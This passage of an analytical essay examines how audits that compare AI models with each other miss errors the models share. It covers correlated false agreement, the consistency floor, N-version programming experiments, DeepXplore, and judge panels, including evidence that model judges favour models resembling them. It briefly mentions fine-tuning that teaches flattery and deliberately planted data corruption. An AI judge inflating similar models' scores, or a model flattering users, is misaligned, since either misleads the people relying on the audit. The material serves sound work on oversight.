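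Vision is the main exception to the general progress. It accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the 18 models, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. The averages don't show whether the best models fail on the same pictures. If they do, the flaw is shared in the way the objection requires. If they fail on different pictures, they are more like people with decay in different teeth, and comparing the models picture by picture would still find every fault.

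## What comparing models can and cannot show an auditor

Developers and auditors now routinely use one AI model to check another, because models are cheaper and faster than human experts. If two models disagree about whether a claim is true, at least one of them is wrong and someone can investigate, but usually nobody investigates when they agree. An audit can therefore miss a flaw that both models share, for much the same reason that a common disease counts as normal under the statistical criterion, except that the reference class may have only two members.

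Gorbett and colleagues studied the simplest audit of this kind, in which two models separately judge the same list of claims. They call it false agreement when both models accept a false claim.

### The arithmetic of false agreement

Suppose the first model accepts a fraction *p*₁ of the false claims and the second accepts *p*₂. The fraction that both accept depends on *p*₁, *p*₂ and how strongly the models' errors are correlated.

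1. For each false claim, give a model 1 if it accepts the claim and 0 if it rejects it. The models' average scores are *p*₁ and *p*₂.
2. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so the average of the product is the rate of false agreement, *F*.
3. The covariance of the scores is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, or *F* − *p*₁*p*₂.
4. The correlation *ρ* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) and √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).
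5. Rearranging gives *F* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap that two unrelated models would have by chance, and the second is the overlap that correlation adds. *F* can't exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because every shared error counts toward both rates.

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same 0.5% of false claims. If the better model errs only where the worse one does, the overlap is 5%. The table also gives two values in between, based on the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models from different families (0.26) and from the same family (0.36).

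| Correlation of errors | False agreement | Better model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% | 43% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

The maximum correlation is below 1 because the worse model makes some errors that the better one doesn't. An auditor who knows only the two models' accuracies can't tell which row applies, and the rate of false agreement differs tenfold between the first row and the last.

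Some overlap is unavoidable when models accept claims too readily. If each of two models accepts 70% of false claims, their errors must overlap on at least 40% of those claims. In just over half of the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested using the models' text answers, the models said yes so often that they were certain to accept some of the same false claims.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

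The formula is of little use to an auditor who doesn't know which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues therefore propose a check that doesn't require this knowledge. The auditor pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is not in Peru", and asks each model about the two separately. Exactly one claim in each pair is false, so if both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same falsehood. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

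Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10% and the consistency floor is 6%. The auditor can tell that both models erred in those six without knowing any geography, because each model contradicted itself. In the other four, at least one model accepted only the false claim, so it didn't contradict itself.

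The hardest errors to detect are those that both models make consistently, such as accepting "Lima is not in Peru" and rejecting "Lima is in Peru." These answers are as consistent as those of two models that are both correct. No statistic computed from the answers alone can separate the two cases, because swapping which claim in a pair is true turns a shared error into a shared success without changing any answer. Without labels, the best upper limit an auditor can put on false agreement is the rate at which both models accept the same claim, true or false. For text answers, the median of this limit was between 71% and 94%, depending on the set of claims, while actual false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

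The consistency floor has an advantage over the statistical criterion because its standard comes from logic, not from what is typical. If all fifty sibling networks accepted both claims about Lima, the auditor could show that every one of them was wrong. But the floor is least informative for models trained to be consistent. They rarely contradict themselves, so the floor falls towards zero however many errors they share. The floor also depends on pairing claims that can't both be true. Someone who paired "Anna has a brother" with "Anna has a sister" would count two correct answers as a contradiction.

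A statistical method from 1979 estimates how often each rater errs from the pattern of agreement among raters, assuming that their errors are independent given the right answer. When models share errors, the method counts their agreement on a falsehood as evidence that it is true. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate an upper limit on false agreement about film reviews, but the measured rate exceeded that limit for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

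### Fifteen models

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They used claims from five datasets, which included simple facts, common misconceptions and judgments about film reviews. To determine whether a model classified a claim as true or false, they used both the probability it gave to answering "yes" and a probe, a simple classifier they had trained on labelled claims to tell true from false by the model's internal activity.

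Before any adjustment, two models' text answers accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, partly because many models answered yes too often. The researchers then adjusted the threshold so that each model's text answers accepted as many claims as its probe did.

| Verdicts taken from | Overlap expected by chance | Overlap added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers, adjusted | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
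| Probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Probing the models' internals reduced false agreement, but almost entirely because the probes were more accurate than the text answers. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers. The comparison also somewhat favours the probes, since only they were trained on labelled examples.

The share of false agreement that the consistency floor could reveal varied greatly. It was between 30% and 78% for the adjusted text answers, depending on the dataset and the adjustment, but only 5% for one kind of probe on yes-or-no questions about a passage. In 73% of the false agreements between those probes, both had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

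On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what the median pair of models agreed on in their adjusted text answers was false. Without labels, an auditor could have established only a lower bound of 2% to 11%.

Choosing the second model from a different family hardly reduced false agreement. With one kind of probe, the rate was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another kind, it was 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families appeared to increase false agreement slightly. However, two of the five families had only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. Without them, both rates in the second comparison are 8.4%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so the lower correlation between families made a difference of about one percentage point. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An auditor choosing a second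 model would do better to measure how much the two models' errors overlap on a sample of labelled claims than to rely on who made the model.

The researchers also trained detectors to pick out the shared errors among claims that both models accepted. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen shared error above a randomly chosen correct agreement, so guessing would score 0.5. The better detector scored 0.82 on the kind of claims it was trained on. On datasets not used in training, detectors averaged 0.64 to 0.66, and some did worse than guessing. On the common misconceptions, 40% of the claims that a detector trained on other datasets ranked as most suspicious were shared errors, compared with 36% of all the claims that both models accepted.

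A detector that read only one model did about as well as one that read both. A probe trained to tell true claims from false ones did better than either, at 0.90. So there was no special sign of two models failing together, and the best way to find the errors that two weak classifiers shared was to use a more accurate one. When no labels are available for new claims, the auditor can still start with those on which the less confident probe had the lowest confidence. That ranking scored 0.71 or 0.77, depending on the probe, better than the transferred detectors.

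### Programs written separately that failed together

Engineers have long relied on comparison. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, a computer runs them all, and a vote among their outputs decides what the system does. The case for it rests on the assumption that separate teams make unrelated mistakes. If each program fails once in a thousand runs and the failures are independent, any given pair fails together only once in a million runs.

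Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs.

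Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). About half of the faults affected more than one program. For example, some students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. The shared faults in the first analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared classroom doesn't explain them. The researchers suggest that some parts of the problem were harder than others.

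The result is a bigger problem for a system with two or three programs than for an audit that compares all 27. At most eight programs ever failed on the same input, so a simple majority of the 27 would have been right every time. At a cutoff of two standard deviations, a failure counts as normal once a fifth of the class has it, which here means six programs. Six or more failed together on only 46 of the 1,255 inputs, and on the rest the statistical criterion would have correctly picked out the failing programs.

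Knight and Leveson judged the correctness of each of the 27 programs by comparing its output with that of a 28th, which had already been run several million times in other tests. They acknowledge that they would have missed a fault common to all 28, though they think such a fault very unlikely and point out that it would only have strengthened their conclusion.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli went further in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that no experiment could justify assuming independent failures at the level of reliability life-critical software needs.

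Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI models as the programmers. They gave the original specification to 23 models working through five coding tools and asked for a program in each of three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently.

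Their totals also show how concentrated the failures were.

1. One can choose three programs out of 48 in 17,296 ways. With a majority vote, these groups of three failed on an average of 130.99 inputs, or about 2,265,600 failures in all.
2. Suppose that 18 of the programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A group of three is outvoted on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, and 5,406 groups do.
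3. These groups would produce 5,406 × 419 = 2,265,114 failures, which is almost the whole total.

Apparently, 18 of the 48 programs, or 37.5%, failed on the same 419 inputs. The main mistake, which many programs made, was to treat the circle through three points as the smallest circle containing them, when a smaller one sometimes exists. A cutoff of two standard deviations would classify the failure as normal on each of these inputs, because more than a third of the programs shared it. Judged against the median, it would still be abnormal, because most programs gave the right answer.

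Voting still helped, removing nearly all the faults peculiar to one program but not the shared fault. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419.

### How much slower is testing by comparison?

Knight (1987), in *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis*, includes a mathematical treatment of what its authors call comparison testing, in which a tester runs several programs on the same inputs and investigates every disagreement. Suppose a fault makes a program fail on a fraction *p* of inputs. On a fraction *r* of those failures, all the other programs give the same wrong answer. A tester with a perfect answer key finds the fault after 1/*p* tests on average. A tester who can only compare has a chance of *p*(1 − *r*) of seeing it on each test, so the search takes 1/(1 − *r*) times as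 long. (This is the worst case, in which finding other faults first doesn't help.)

If the other programs hide half of the failures (*r* = 0.5), the search takes twice as long. It takes ten times as long if they hide 90%, and fifty times as long if they hide 98%. The extra time is often acceptable, because a computer can run millions of comparisons while a person works out a few correct answers. Comparison is therefore almost as good as an answer key unless *r* is very close to 1. If *r* is 1, comparison will never reveal the fault.

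Two of the students' faults usually caused the same failures on some inputs and separate failures on others, and they rarely overlapped completely. The AI-written programs were much more alike. Ron and colleagues found that 21 of them failed at least once, and that 121 of the 210 possible pairs among those 21 failed on exactly the same inputs. Since the outputs are all true-or-false values, the wrong answers were probably identical too. A tester who had only one of these pairs to compare might therefore never see a disagreement.

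### Networks that test each other

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) brought comparison testing to neural networks. Its method starts with an input that several networks classify in the same way, such as a photograph of a road. It then changes the input in small steps, chosen to make one network's answer change while the others' stay the same. The method also looks for inputs that activate neurons no earlier test has activated, so that the tests exercise more of each network. Limits on the changes keep the input realistic, for instance by allowing the method only to lighten or darken the whole photograph.

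Pei and colleagues tested 15 networks, three for each of five datasets, and found thousands of disagreements. Finding one took a laptop about a second on average. In one case, a driving network turned left for a photograph of a bend but turned right, towards the guard rail, for a slightly darker copy. Nobody had to label the photographs, because if the networks disagreed about which way to turn, at least one had to be wrong. The researchers also labelled new images of handwritten digits by majority vote and used them for further training. This raised accuracy by one to three percentage points more than other ways of choosing extra images did.

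DeepXplore acknowledges that its method can't find a mistake that all the tested networks make. It doesn't consider this a significant problem in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. This assumes that networks built independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson had rejected that assumption for programs three decades earlier, and the evidence on shared errors among later models doesn't support it either. Suman Jana, who co-wrote the paper, later worked with Gorbett on measuring false agreement.

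The method is also slower when the networks are alike. Pei and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed in a chosen number of training images. With 10,000 different images, the search took about 257 steps to find a disagreement. With 100 it took 616, and with only one it found none in 1,000 steps. This is a problem for combining comparison testing with Boorse's theory, because the sibling networks that make the fairest reference class are also the least useful for checking each other.

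### Audits that take other models as the norm

One can sort current audit designs by where they get their standard. The classification below is extrapolated from the debate about disease, and real audits often combine several designs.

| Audit design | Source of the standard | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an earlier or rival model | The other model | New faults | Faults that both models have |
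| Differences between a base model and its fine-tuned version | The base model | Changes made by fine-tuning | Inherited faults |
| Panel of model judges | The majority of the panel | Errors of a minority | Errors that most judges share |
| Labelled truth | An answer key | Wrong answers, however common | Questions without labels, mistakes in the key |
| Logical checks | Consistency | Contradictions, however common | Consistent errors |
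| Written requirements | The developer's documents | Departures from the documents | Whatever the documents leave out |
| Planted flaws | A record of what someone planted | Weaknesses in the audit itself | Natural flaws unlike the planted ones |

The first three designs compare a model with other models. They don't all calculate a mean and a standard deviation, but all three can miss a flaw if it is common enough.

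**Earlier and rival models.** Comparing a model with an earlier one is a good way to find regressions, which are tasks that the old model could do and the new one can't. Suppose an old model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and its replacement answers 920. The new model has corrected 60 of the old errors, introduced 40 new ones, and repeated the other 40 in the same words. An auditor with no answer key can list the 100 questions on which the models differ and ask an expert to check only those. The expert would find every regression by checking a tenth of the questions, whereas the overall score would not reveal any because it improved.

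The 40 repeated errors are among the 900 questions on which the models agree. The auditor can still estimate how many there are by having the expert check a random sample of the agreements. A sample of 100 will contain four or five of the errors on average, with about a 1% chance of containing none. This works because the expert's standard doesn't come from the models. Together the two checks need 200 expert answers instead of 1,000.

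Without such a sample, an old flaw can go undetected indefinitely, like the grammatical errors that persisted throughout training in the model Manna and colleagues studied.

A developer can also use the comparison in a release rule that allows a new model to carry a risk if models already on the market carry it. The loader's manufacturer in the Barker case made a similar argument. Such a rule has some merit, because if five other models already explain how to make a certain poison, holding back a sixth may not protect many people.

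But the rule concerns the harm one more model would add, and it doesn't show that the model is sound. It can also let standards slip. Suppose every developer may release a model that gives dangerous answers up to one percentage point more often than its latest rival. If the first model gives them 2% of the time, the eleventh can give them 12% of the time under this rule. Requiring each model to be no worse than its rivals would stop the slippage, but it would never require anyone to improve. A fixed baseline, such as what people can do without any AI model, would also stop it. A flaw can be worth fixing whether or not it is normal, as Boorse said of common conditions.

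An auditor can look for what fine-tuning did to a model by comparing its answers or internal activity with those of the base model. This narrows the search. If fine-tuning taught a network to flatter its users, the auditor can concentrate on what changed instead of examining the whole network, which may have billions of weights. But the comparison doesn't show which changes are faults, since deliberately removing a dangerous ability also produces a difference. It would also tend to miss flaws that the base model already had, such as the cognitive biases that *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* traced to pretraining, because they appear in both models.

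Developers often have several models vote on whether an answer is good, hoping they will correct each other's mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. Each model read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then compared the models' verdicts with the majority view of 100 people.

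The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts that into the number of independent judges who would carry as much information:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For nine judges, this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. More judges of the same sort wouldn't help much, because the result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges agreed with the human majority on 72.0% of 1,000 questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94% by voting. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if they were independent. They all gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them, or about one in eleven. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between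 this panel and an independent one.

Kohli counted whatever answer most people chose as correct, so its standard is a kind of population norm. Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the panel's errors may be reasonable readings. But the effective number of votes was also about two when the panel chose the better of two answers, a different task on which it was much more accurate.

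Judges may also be biased towards models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were more like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, though on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If a judge shares a model's misconception, it will presumably mark the resulting answer as correct.

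Voting also can't produce a right answer when every model on the panel gives a wrong one. Chen points out that the accuracy of any method of choosing among the models' answers is therefore at most 1 minus the rate at which all the models fail together. All 67 models failed together on 5.2% of the competition mathematics problems, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%.

### Audits that take the norm from elsewhere

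The other four designs can find a flaw that every model has, but each has its own blind spot.

**Labelled truth** is the most direct check. Chen could count the mathematics problems that every model got wrong because each problem had a known answer. The drawback is the number of labels needed. Even with a perfect answer key, a tester needs about 3/*p* random tests for a 95% chance of triggering a fault that affects a fraction *p* of inputs. A test with 1,000 labelled questions is therefore likely to catch faults that affect three inputs in a thousand, but not much rarer ones. The NASA report's example, a fault that affects one input in a million, would require about three million tests. Few people could label that many answers by hand, which is why testers turned to comparison.

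Logical checks, such as the consistency floor, don't need labelled claims, so a computer can apply them to millions of claims. They are also useful for judging a single model, since one contradiction is enough to prove an error. But if every network that checks doses of medicine approves the same dangerous dose and also classifies it as safe, logical checks will find no contradiction.

OpenAI's 2026 tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec use written requirements as the standard. So does the experiment by Ron and colleagues, which judged AI-written programs by a reference version of the specified system. The experiment also shows how a written requirement can fail to settle a case. The specification didn't make clear whether programs should measure an angle directly or through the angle on the other side. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic but can give different answers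 in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Programs by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, used the second method, and Ron and colleagues counted the resulting differences as failures, though it would be as reasonable to blame the specification.

**Planted flaws** test the auditor as much as the model. Someone puts a known fault into a system, and the auditor tries to find it. The NASA report describes a 1972 technique by H. D. Mills that adds errors to a program to measure how well testing works. If testers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 30 genuine ones, they might conclude that they have found three-quarters of all errors and that about 10 genuine ones remain. That conclusion holds only if genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones.

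There is reason to doubt that comparing models can reveal a flaw they share, because the method relies on finding inputs where they disagree. Pei and colleagues relabelled 30% of the nines as ones in a collection of handwritten digits, then trained one network on the corrupted collection and another on the original. They searched for images that the clean network called nine and the corrupted network called one, and looked for the most similar images in the training data. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled nines.

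The method worked very well, but the experiment made the flaw rare by planting it in only one of the two networks, so it was bound to cause disagreements. If both networks had learned from the corrupted collection, they would probably have made much the same mistakes, leaving the search few disagreements to examine. Finding planted flaws with a clean model for comparison is therefore weak evidence that an auditor can find flaws that models share.

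A harder test would be to plant the same flaw in every model the auditor can examine, including the base model and any judges. An auditor who compared those models would find nothing unusual, but one with an answer key or a clear written requirement might still find the flaw.
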